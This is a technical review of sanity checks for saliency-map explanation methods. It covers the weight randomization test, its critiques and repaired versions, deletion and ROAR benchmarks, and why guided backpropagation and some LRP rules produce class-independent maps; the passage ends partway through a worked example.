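For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a new network of the same design instead of damaging an old one. They shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained the network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95 percent of those images. Because the labels were now unrelated to the pictures, the network could only memorize them, and it did no better than guessing on new images.

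Adebayo and colleagues also trained a network on randomly assigned labels and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images. If the maps match, they can't explain the relationship between images and labels, because only one of the networks learned that relationship. For example, if the heatmap for a CT scan doesn't change when the network is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it doesn't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis. One reviewer of the paper was not fully convinced, since the features that help a network classify an image might also help it memorize one.

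### Measuring how much a map changes

Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between two heatmaps in four ways. The first two use the Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels in each map by attribution and compares the rankings. It is 1 if the orders are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. One version keeps the signs of the attributions and the other uses their absolute values. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. The fourth correlates the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarize the directions of the edges in each small block of a map.

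To check that unrelated images would not also produce high values, they compared real heatmaps with random noise. Averaged over 50 photographs, all four measures were within 0.005 of zero.

### Which methods passed

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Their maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights and again in the label test, where the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially in the label test.

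Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel. Adebayo and colleagues reported that neither kind of map changed, however many layers they randomized. For example, a network trained to estimate children's bone age and a completely random copy of it produced virtually indistinguishable guided backpropagation maps of an X-ray. A bug affected the guided backpropagation results, as described below. The label test did change the guided backpropagation maps, but they still gave positive values to most of each digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted them as sensible.

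In maps that integrated gradients and gradient times input produced for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been given random weights. The rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM and HOG all showed that these maps still resembled the trained network's maps. The signed rank correlation, however, dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, because the signs bore no consistent relation to those in the original maps.

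### Why the image shows through

Both of these methods multiply a derivative by the pixel's value, or by its distance from the baseline. That factor comes from the image, so randomizing the network doesn't touch it. Here is gradient times input for four pixels, first with the derivatives of a trained network and then with random ones:

| Pixel value | Trained derivative | Attribution | Random derivative | Attribution |
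|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | −5 | −1.2 | −6 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | −1 | −10 |

The four attributions have the same order by absolute value in both cases, so their rank correlation is 1. With the signs included, it is −0.2. A heatmap that shows only absolute values would look almost the same for the two networks, although the brightest pixel is strong evidence for the class in one network and strong evidence against it in the other.

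In a similar experiment, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed image by random vectors and found that the image dominates the product, especially when most pixels are zero, as in MNIST. The reviewer who doubted the label test thought the underlying problem was that these methods treat zero as special. Treating zero as special makes some sense for MNIST, where zero means no ink, but in a photograph zero means black, which is a color like any other.

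Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect by computing integrated gradients with and without the multiplier. On an Inception network, the maps computed without it looked random from the third randomized layer onward, and their SSIM with the original was almost half that of the ordinary maps. This is good evidence that the multiplier, not the averaged gradient, preserves the look of the image.

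They then repeated the test on text, with BERT, a language model, which they had trained further to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. This time both versions of integrated gradients passed. The typical cosine similarity between the attributions before and after randomization was close to zero. (Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers, and is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other.)

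Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain the difference by how people display attributions for text. A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and integrated gradients assigns an attribution to every number in the list. People can't interpret these attributions individually, so a program adds them up to get one score per word. Positive and negative values then largely cancel, and embeddings have no visible outline as a bird in an image does. Conclusions about integrated gradients drawn from images therefore don't carry over to text.

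### The comparison with edge detectors

An edge detector marks places in an image where brightness changes sharply. It uses no classifier and no training data, so it would fail both tests completely. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with heatmaps for the same photographs and found a striking resemblance. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the most similar maps, as measured by SSIM. When the researchers erased everything except the edges from a photograph, the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much the same as before.

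An animal's outline is usually a sensible feature for a classifier to use, so a viewer who sees the outline in a heatmap may take it as confirmation that the classifier uses it. But an edge detector would also highlight that outline.

To explain where the edges come from, Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a very simple network. It slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over a gray image $x$, applies a ReLU, and adds up the results:

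$$l(x) = \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big)$$

Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the ReLU at position $(i,j)$ is active and 0 if not. Away from the border, the gradient is then:

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m} \, w_{km}$$

The weights $w_{km}$ are the same everywhere in the image, so the derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In an area of uniform brightness, the units are all in the same state, so the derivative is the same at every pixel. Near an edge, only some units are active, so the derivative changes.

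A single row of pixels is enough to show this. Suppose that each unit takes twice the pixel on its left, plus its own pixel, minus twice the pixel on its right, and that the row jumps from brightness 1 to brightness 5:

| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value before the ReLU | 1 | 1 | −7 | −3 | 5 | 5 |
| Active | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Derivative | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

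Farther from the jump, every derivative is 1. The gradient map marks the edge, although nobody trained this filter to do anything.

Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that "perhaps" something similar happens in networks with many layers. The analysis also doesn't prove that the edges are a fault. As the same reviewer pointed out, a network with one convolutional layer is more or less an edge detector, so an accurate map of it should show edges. Looking like an edge map doesn't prove failure in deeper networks either. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces SEAMS, a method whose maps can resemble the output of an edge detector. In its test on 100 ImageNet photographs, the regions highlighted before and after randomizing every weight overlapped in only 4 percent of their combined area.

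### A correction to the guided backpropagation result

Part of the original result for guided backpropagation came from a programming error. Before publication, a 2018 review of the paper questioned whether the implementation was correct and noted that the Guided Grad-CAM pictures looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation ones. They should have differed wherever the Grad-CAM map was zero, because Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

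In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) reran the test and got different guided backpropagation maps. They confirmed a bug in the original code that had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were randomized. In an erratum in their code repository, Adebayo and colleagues have since withdrawn their statement that guided backpropagation is completely invariant to the weights. The maps don't depend on the weights of the higher layers, but randomizing the lower layers distorts the maps. The map from a completely random network still looks very much like the input image.

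According to the erratum, the overall findings stand, which seems fair for guided backpropagation. The last layers turn visual features into scores for particular classes, so a map that doesn't depend on them can't explain why the network chose its answer. But the stronger claim, that the map has nothing to do with the model, was wrong. The X-ray example probably needs the same caution, since the trained network was compared with one whose early layers were random too. The result for Guided Grad-CAM is also doubtful. The method multiplies two maps, and one of them, the Grad-CAM map, does depend on the last layers, so the product normally should too.

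Sixt and colleagues also found failures that the first study had missed. They tested methods that alter the rules of backpropagation on three networks, using 200 images for each. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) failed, as did guided backpropagation, because of the mathematics of their backward rules. On VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, the failing methods produced nearly the same maps even after convolutional layers were randomized. The only method tested that passed was DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity for a reference input.

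### The test in 2026

Researchers still apply the weight randomization test to new models and methods, although *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* argues that the choice of tasks confounded the original experiments. Saini and Manikandan (2026), in *FedXCrop*, used it on a classifier that identifies crop diseases from photographs of leaves. They randomized the network from the top down and measured the rank correlation with the original maps:

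| Random layers | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier layer only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Randomizing the layer that distinguishes the diseases hardly changed the SmoothGrad maps. Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails, and that image structure determines much of its map. They averaged absolute gradients, so their comparison can't detect changes of sign. The earlier blocks were also still intact in the first two rows, and even a random classifier layer uses the features those blocks extract. They tested one network on 40 pictures of apple leaves, so the results don't show that SmoothGrad fails everywhere.

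The result still affects how to interpret their finding that the brightest point of the SmoothGrad map fell on diseased tissue in more than 60 percent of images, against about 16 percent by chance. Lesions contrast strongly with healthy leaf, so a method that merely follows contrast would also find them, even if the network had not learned to recognize them.

A broader comparison comes from *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which randomized VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 and compared the maps for 565 photographs. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches and passes information between them. KernelSHAP is the version of SHAP that fits a linear model in the manner of LIME. The rank correlations here use absolute values:

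| Method | VGG-16, rank | VGG-16, HOG | ViT-B/16, rank | ViT-B/16, HOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 | 0.07 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| LIME | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

LIME and KernelSHAP have very high HOG values because the outlines of their superpixels come from the image alone and appear in every map, whatever the weights. The low rank correlations show that the values inside the outlines changed. Someone who glanced at two of these maps might notice only the shared outlines and think the maps agree.

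The same pattern appears on the vision transformer, where similarity is near zero for the gradient and integrated gradients keep some of the image. However, the experiment left several trained parts of this model in place, including the weights that determine how patches attend to one another, so "fully randomized" is not quite accurate. Some of the remaining similarity may reflect these trained parts.

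*Playing the Network Backward* also measured changes in the calculations behind the maps. It treats an attribution as the sum of many routes from the output back to the pixels. These routes changed sharply from the first randomized layer, even for methods whose maps kept much of their structure. A calculation can therefore depend on the weights even when the resulting map hardly shows it. *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges that this doesn't make the map any more suitable for debugging.

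Whether a map passes the test can also depend on how similarity is measured. Suppose a map gives three patches the values 10, 11 and 12, and after randomization they become 12, 11 and 10. The cosine similarity is 0.99, although the ranking has reversed completely. Smooth maps with no negative values tend to keep a high cosine similarity in this way. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports an example from a vision transformer for medical images. The model's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.96 after randomization, so it fails by that measure. It passes by two others, because the rank correlation was negative and the top tenth of patches overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

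Some new methods fail much as guided backpropagation did. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG-16 and found that the maps from SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of about 0.99 with the original maps.

Researchers can also run the test on contrastive explanations. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a vision transformer that breaks its decisions down into contributions from parts of the image. Randomizing the stored class prototypes reduced accuracy on bird photographs from 92 to 1.5 percent, and the rank correlation between the old and new contrastive contributions was zero. Results on aircraft photographs were nearly the same.

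## What a weight randomization test can and cannot show

The weight randomization test assumes that destroying what a network has learned should change any heatmap that explains the network. Critics mostly accept this assumption, but they dispute whether an unchanged map always counts against the method that produced it, and whether a larger change means a better method.

### When the picture contains only one object

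Yona and Greenfeld (2021) begin *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* with handwritten digits. An MNIST image contains only a digit. Even a random network may respond to its strokes, so a map for that network could reasonably highlight the digit, as the map for a trained network should. The two maps would then match because there is nothing else to highlight, and the match would not be evidence about the method. They suspect that something similar happens with ImageNet photographs, which usually show one centered object.

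They express the problem as a causal graph with four variables: the task, the image, the network (trained or random) and the map. Arrows run from the image and the network to the map, because the method uses both. Arrows also run from the task to the network, which learns that task, and from the task to the image, which comes from the task's data. The task therefore influences both the network and, through the image, the map. Yona and Greenfeld call this confounding, and their remedy is to compare maps over several tasks:

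$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[ S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \big] \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S(x; M_t)$ is the map of image $x$ for a network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is a random network, and the probability is the chance that the image came from task $t$. The original test includes only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

"Confounding" seems slightly too strong, because the original test compares two networks on the same image, and holding the image fixed already blocks the route from the task through the image to the map. But one task is still not enough to judge a method. It gives only one term of the sum, and that term can be close to zero even for a good method. Results can also differ between images and text, as Kokhlikyan and colleagues found when integrated gradients passed only on text.

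Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks that a network can learn only by looking at particular parts of the image:

- **Half-deleted digits.** They deleted the bottom half of about half the MNIST images and trained a network to tell which images were intact. On intact digits, its guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network.
- **Digits with shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the addition and another to name the digit, each with 99 percent accuracy. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network.
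- **Paired photographs.** They placed a picture from one group of five ImageNet classes, such as an espresso, beside one from another group, such as a baboon. The correct label always came from the first group. After further training on these pairs, a network reached about 77 percent accuracy, and both methods highlighted only the espresso. For a random network, and for the same network before the further training, the maps highlighted both pictures.

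These results show that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. However, Yona and Greenfeld compared the maps by eye. Training on a new task can also change a network's early layers, on which guided backpropagation is known to depend. A stricter experiment would keep the early layers fixed and change only the last ones. The results therefore refute the claim that guided backpropagation does not depend on the weights at all, but not the narrower claim that it does not depend on the layers that determine the choice among classes.

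### Noise gets the best score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the test measures change. Let $A$ be a patch of the original map and $B$ the same patch after randomization. SSIM contains this product:

$$\frac{c + 2 m_A m_B}{c + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \times \frac{d + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B)}{d + v_A + v_B}$$

The $m$ terms are the patches' means, the $v$ terms are their variances, and $c$ and $d$ are small constants. The covariance, $\mathrm{cov}(A, B)$, measures how much the two patches rise and fall together. Binder and colleagues prove that if the means are fixed and the covariance can't be negative, the expected size of the product is smallest when the covariance is zero, as it is for independent noise.

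Suppose both patches have mean 0 and variance 1, and $d$ is 0.01. If a method's maps keep some common structure, with a covariance of 0.5, the similarity is 0.50. If the method returns random numbers, the similarity is about 0.005. The test treats low similarity as good, so it scores the random numbers as better. Binder and colleagues also prove that Spearman rank correlation and mean squared error have the same weakness.

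The gradient of a ReLU network varies so erratically from pixel to pixel that its statistics resemble noise. A low similarity between gradient maps before and after randomization therefore reflects both their dependence on the weights and their roughness, and the test can't separate the two. The roughness is a real property of the network's derivatives, but it doesn't justify ranking the gradient above a smoother method whose maps also change.

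Researchers still use such scores. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) replaces the weights of ten randomly chosen layers and measures dependence on the weights as one minus the absolute correlation between the heatmaps from before and after the replacement. A method that produced pure noise would score close to 1, the maximum.

The measures can also disagree. When *Hidden Monotonicity* randomized the last layers of VGG-16, the rank correlation for deconvolution, a close relative of guided backpropagation, was 0.999 and SSIM was 0.481. For DeepLIFT, they were 0.274 and 0.716. Deconvolution hardly responds to the last layers and DeepLIFT responds strongly if measured by rank correlation, but deconvolution responds more if measured by SSIM.

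### What survives when the top layers are random

The test usually randomizes layers starting from the output, so the lower layers stay intact at first. Binder and colleagues write the partly randomized network as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact part and $g$ the random part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, neither does $f$, whatever weights $g$ has. A faithful map should give that pixel an attribution near zero both before and after randomization, so some similarity between the maps is correct.

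They illustrated this by replacing the weights of VGG-16 above layer 12 with five different sets of random weights. Their LRP maps still marked faces, the outline of a fish, and a golf ball and flagstick, and left a lake and grass mostly blank.

Strongly active units also tend to remain influential when the weights are randomized. Suppose one group of units is at least $K$ times as active as another, and a unit in the next layer sums their activities using random weights drawn from a zero-mean normal distribution. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group's total exceeds it is at most the probability that a Cauchy variable with scale $\sqrt{n_{\text{weak}}/n_{\text{strong}}}$ is larger than $K$, where $n_{\text{weak}}$ and $n_{\text{strong}}$ are the numbers of units in each group. For groups of equal size and $K = 10$, this is about 3 percent.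 The random weights change the network's output, but the same regions of the image usually still drive it.

In some networks, even the output survives. ResNet-34 has skip connections, which copy a layer's input and add it to the layer's output, so information can bypass a randomized layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of this network, the new logits of the 1,000 classes were still significantly correlated with the old ones. Such a network behaves roughly like a sum:

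$$f(x) \approx A(x; \theta) + B(x)$$

Only $A$ depends on the random weights $\theta$, so for a linear attribution method the map is also a sum of two parts, one of which stays the same. When one late layer was randomized, the part of the LRP map from the skip connection hardly changed. The part from the random weights changed a lot, but it was weaker, so the whole map looked almost the same. A method whose map changed completely would have been wrong, because the skip connection does not depend on $\theta$.

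This explains why a good method's maps might stay moderately similar after randomization, but some unchanged maps still indicate a fault in the method. VGG-16 has no skip connections, and randomizing its final layers makes its class scores meaningless, so a map for "husky" should at least change in which regions count for the class and which count against it. Activity that survives randomization also can't explain the failures that Sixt and colleagues traced to the methods' backward rules.

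Binder and colleagues suggest that randomizing from the input upward may be more informative, because it destroys the strongly active features first. The choice of procedure can change the result greatly, so a reader who sees only one result could easily misjudge the method being tested. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tests a method that explains how far apart a network places two inputs. At the fourth layer, the rank correlation was 0.92 when only that layer's weights were shuffled, 0.02 in the top-down sequence and −0.18 in the bottom-up sequence.

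### Signed and unsigned maps

Many of the original comparisons used the absolute values of the attributions. As Binder and colleagues report, Sundararajan and Taly found in 2018 that integrated gradients pass the test if the attributions keep their signs. The argument about active units helps explain this result, since a random weight can easily reverse the sign of a large contribution without making it small.

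Binder and colleagues also object to dividing each map by its largest value before the comparison, because that value depends on a few extreme pixels and can vary greatly from map to map. They divide by the root mean square instead.

Whether to test signed or unsigned maps depends on which kind people will see. If a program shows a doctor an unsigned map, and that map looks the same when the network's weights are randomized, the failure is a good reason to distrust the picture, even if the signed values behind it would pass. But it doesn't show that the calculation ignores the weights.

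### Two repaired tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) offer two new versions of the weight randomization test, which they call the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Two of the four researchers also worked on the critique by Binder and colleagues.

**Smooth MPRT** reduces noise by averaging the maps for many slightly noisy copies of the image, first for the original network and then for the randomized one, and comparing the averages. Hedström and colleagues recommend 50 copies, since the results change little beyond that. With this averaging, SSIM rose strongly for the gradient and SmoothGrad, so those methods looked worse, while it barely changed for guided backpropagation and one version of LRP. The largest gap between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. This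 narrowing supports the argument about noise, but most of the gap remained, so the kind of noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of it.

**Efficient MPRT** avoids comparing the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's attributions into bins and computes the entropy, which is low when most attributions fall into a few bins and high when they spread evenly. The score is the relative rise after all the weights are random:

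$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map for the random network, and $p_i$ is the share of attributions in bin $i$. If the four shares change from 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.25 each, the entropy rises from 0.94 to 1.39, and the score is 0.47.

Under this test, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original result. No method came first on all four combinations of network and data. Random attributions, which Hedström and colleagues included as a control, consistently ranked lower than in the original test, as they should, but in some settings they still narrowly beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP.

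Efficient MPRT cannot detect a change that only moves pixel values around the heatmap, because the bins record how many pixels have each value but not where those pixels are. If randomization moved the highlighted region from the dog to the sky without changing the values, the score would be zero, the same as for an unchanged heatmap.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the three tests were, by checking whether their results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. All the scores were between 0.52 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original test never had the best score in 16 comparisons, but the differences were often smaller than the standard deviations, so the repairs seem to be modest improvements.

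### Other tests rank the methods differently

Binder and colleagues began their critique because guided backpropagation and LRP do poorly on weight randomization but well on a type of deletion test. Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, they blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image and tracked the probability of the class. The probability fell substantially more with guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP than with the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients.

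Binder, Montavon, Müller and Samek helped introduce LRP in 2015. This does not affect their proofs, but it is a reason to want independent comparisons in which LRP does well. The deletion result also shows less than it might seem to. Most of the photographs show one main object, so a method that finds the object may do well without depending on the class. Ranking patches by their average attribution may also favor smooth maps over speckled ones. *Hidden Monotonicity* gives a more recent example of the same disagreement. SplitLRP fails weight randomization by rank correlation, but in some of its configurations it had a better deletion score than integrated gradients.

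The remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) gives yet another ranking. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average color, then trained networks from scratch on the altered images and measured how much accuracy fell. They used three photo collections and trained five new networks for each setting.

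When 90 percent of the pixels were removed at random, the original network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from about 77 percent to 0.5 percent, while newly trained networks still reached 63.5 percent. Most of the drop without retraining therefore happened because the images were unfamiliar to the network, rather than because information was lost.

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking, and no better than a simple edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages noisy gradients, also did no better than random. The two methods that did well were SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of those gradients, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

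| Method | Weight randomization | Deletion, Binder and colleagues | ROAR, Hooker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passes | Worse than guided backpropagation and LRP | Worse than random |
| Integrated gradients | Passes with signs; image structure remains without them | Worse than guided backpropagation and LRP | Worse than random |
| Guided backpropagation | Fails for the higher layers | Better than the gradient methods | Worse than random |

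ROAR doesn't settle which of the other tests to believe. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test the original network, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a piece of redundant information has been removed.

The shape of the removed area also affects the result. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed a random half of each bird photograph. Accuracy was 71 percent when they removed scattered pixels and 28 percent when they removed a single rectangle. They then smoothed the maps from several methods with a Gaussian filter, which used no information about the network, and the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons.

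A map can lose all its information about a network and still get a better ROAR score. Suppose an image has two independent black-or-white pixels, and its label is the value of the first. A map that gives the higher rank to whichever pixel the network treats as more important contains some information about the network. If we replace it with a map that always ranks the first pixel higher, that information is lost. The ROAR score still improves, because removing the first pixel always removes all information about the label.

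This bias may explain some of the rankings. In a ROAR experiment on small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found no drop in accuracy for integrated gradients or guided backpropagation until 70 percent of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did much better. The paper's own method did about as well as Grad-CAM once its maps were smoothed.

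### What follows from passing or failing

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the weight randomization test as a necessary condition for any explanation method. This needs qualifying, because a faithful map should stay the same if the score still depends on the image in the same way after randomization. The map should normally change if randomization changes how the network computes the score, but two different networks may rely on the same pixels, as in the digit example.

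Failing the test is evidence against a method only if randomization changed the relevant behavior of the network. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) reports the network's accuracy alongside the similarity of the maps. For Ablation CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, the maps became less similar as accuracy fell, but for Eigen CAM, another relative, they did not. Accuracy over many images is only a rough guide to a single decision. To test an explanation of why a network chose "husky" over "wolf" for a photograph, one should check that randomization changed both the margin between those two logits for that photograph and how the margin responds to changes in the image.

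Passing a weight randomization test shows that a map depends on the model's weights, but not that it is faithful. If we multiply every attribution in a faithful signed map by −1, the reversed map depends on the weights as much as the original does. The rank correlation and SSIM between the maps from before and after randomization are also the same as for the original. But the reversed map presents the strongest evidence for "husky" as the strongest evidence against it.

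A method can also be modified to pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input and LRP by comparing the gradients of all the class logits and setting some pixels to zero. The paper suggests only that these changes "possibly" improve the maps in other ways.

Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the test only to detect whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Papers differ in whether they treat the test as a measure of faithfulness. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it under fidelity, its term for faithfulness. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather-forecasting network, reports "sensitivity" from weight randomization separately from "faithfulness" from deletion tests. Sarpong and Commey also ask for both kinds of result in their checklist. Keeping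 the two separate seems better, since a map can do well on one and badly on the other.

Anyone reporting a pass should also specify which layers were randomized. Hedström and colleagues found that the maps from all ten methods they tested changed to some degree when the whole network was randomized, and they count this as a pass for each method. One of the ten, guided backpropagation, can pass because of the early layers alone, even if the layers that separate "husky" from "wolf" have no effect on its map.

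## Why some backpropagation rules lose the output they are meant to explain

Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) start from the logit of one chosen class, but they produce nearly the same map for every class because they change the signal as they pass it back to the pixels. Guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, and some LRP rules push the signal toward the same pattern whichever class it started from.

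### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) compares three rules for sending a signal back through a ReLU. The ordinary gradient blocks signals to inactive units, and guided backpropagation blocks negative signals as well. DeconvNet, an older method from Zeiler and Fergus, blocks only negative signals, so for units with inputs 1, 2 and −1 and arriving signals 0.4, −0.5 and 1.1, it passes on 0.4, 0 and 1.1. Blocking negative signals is equivalent to applying an extra ReLU in the backward pass.

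Their proof concerns a very small network, with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, and one fully connected layer that outputs the logits. It assumes that:

- all the weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$;
- the network has many filters, each of which covers only a small patch of the image;
- all the patches have about the same overall magnitude, and border effects are negligible.

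Let $y_j$ be patch $j$ of the image, $w_i$ filter $i$, and $V_{ijk}$ the weight that connects filter $i$ at patch $j$ to the logit of class $k$. Apart from a scaling factor, the guided backpropagation map at patch $j$ is then:

$$\sum_i \max(V_{ijk}, 0) \; w_i \; \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y_j > 0]$$

The class appears only in the weights $V_{ijk}$. After the extra ReLU sets their negative values to zero, these weights average $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, a positive number that is the same for every class. With many filters, the sum depends only on that average, so it doesn't depend on the class.

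The remaining part is a sum of the filters that responded to the patch. Random filters point in all directions equally often, but the ReLU keeps only those that point roughly the same way as the patch. For example, suppose a patch has two pixels with values 3 and 4. The filters (25, 0) and (−7, 24) are mirror images of each other around this patch, so they are equally likely, and both respond to it. Their sum is (18, 24), which is six times the patch. The sum for each patch is therefore a scaled copy of that patch, and the overlapping copies add up to the image.

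For the ordinary gradient, $V_{ijk}$ keeps its sign and averages to zero, so the copies cancel and the map is noise. DeconvNet also gives noise in this network, because its backward pass doesn't depend on which filters responded. If a max-pooling layer is added, the signal goes back only to the most active unit in each neighborhood. DeconvNet then uses mostly filters that responded, and it too recovers much of the image.

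The small patches matter because larger patches need more filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that a 3 by 3 color patch needs at most on the order of 1,000 filters for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, every unit covers the whole image. Even with 70,000 hidden units and an image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, such a network produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

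Without the assumption about magnitudes, the formula divides each patch by its own magnitude, so faint patches appear as strongly as bright ones. The result is still a picture of the input and still doesn't depend on the class.

### From random networks to trained ones

The proof assumes random weights, so it doesn't cover the trained networks that people want to explain. Nie and colleagues argue that training makes the recovery partial. The first trained filters respond mostly to edges, so the recovery leaves out patches without edges, and later convolutional layers filter out more. Their argument that the class still doesn't matter is weak. They point out that two units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 have weights with very similar histograms, and infer that both units would send back nearly the same picture. But two units can have the same collection of weights attached to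 different features, and would then send back different pictures.

Nie and colleagues computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the distance between the two maps. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, both in a trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights. They also changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labeled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps barely changed. Finally, they kept the trained convolutional layers and gave the fully connected layers random weights, and this barely changed the guided backpropagation map.

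The gradient results are hard to interpret because noisy maps differ greatly whether or not they contain information about the class, and gradients can change sharply under faint noise even when the label stays the same. The other results don't have this problem, because if the maps for "panda" and "busby" are almost identical, they can't explain why the network switched from one to the other.

### Multiplying positive matrices

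LRP has no extra ReLU, so its failure needs another explanation. The basic rule counts negative contributions as well as positive ones when it divides a unit's relevance among its inputs. If a unit has relevance 8 and its inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2, they receive 12, 4 and −8. A common alternative, the $z^+$ rule, counts only positive contributions, so the same inputs receive 6, 2 and 0:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\max(z_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_{i'} \max(z_{i'j}, 0)} \, R_j$$

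This rule, also known as LRP-$\alpha_1\beta_0$, is equivalent to Excitation Backpropagation when used in every layer, according to *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020).

Sixt and colleagues wrote each layer's step as a matrix. If $Z_l$ contains the fractions for layer $l$ and $v$ is the starting vector, with the explained class's logit in one position and zeros elsewhere, the heatmap is:

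$$R = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n \, v$$

None of these matrices has a negative entry. Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one as the chain grows longer, provided that the matrices themselves settle toward a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. A rank-one matrix has the form $c\gamma^\top$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are fixed vectors, so for any starting vector:

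$$c\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\, c$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so the class can change the scale or the sign of the map, but the pattern is always $c$.

A network with two units per layer is enough to show the effect. Suppose the four layers, from the top down, have these matrices:

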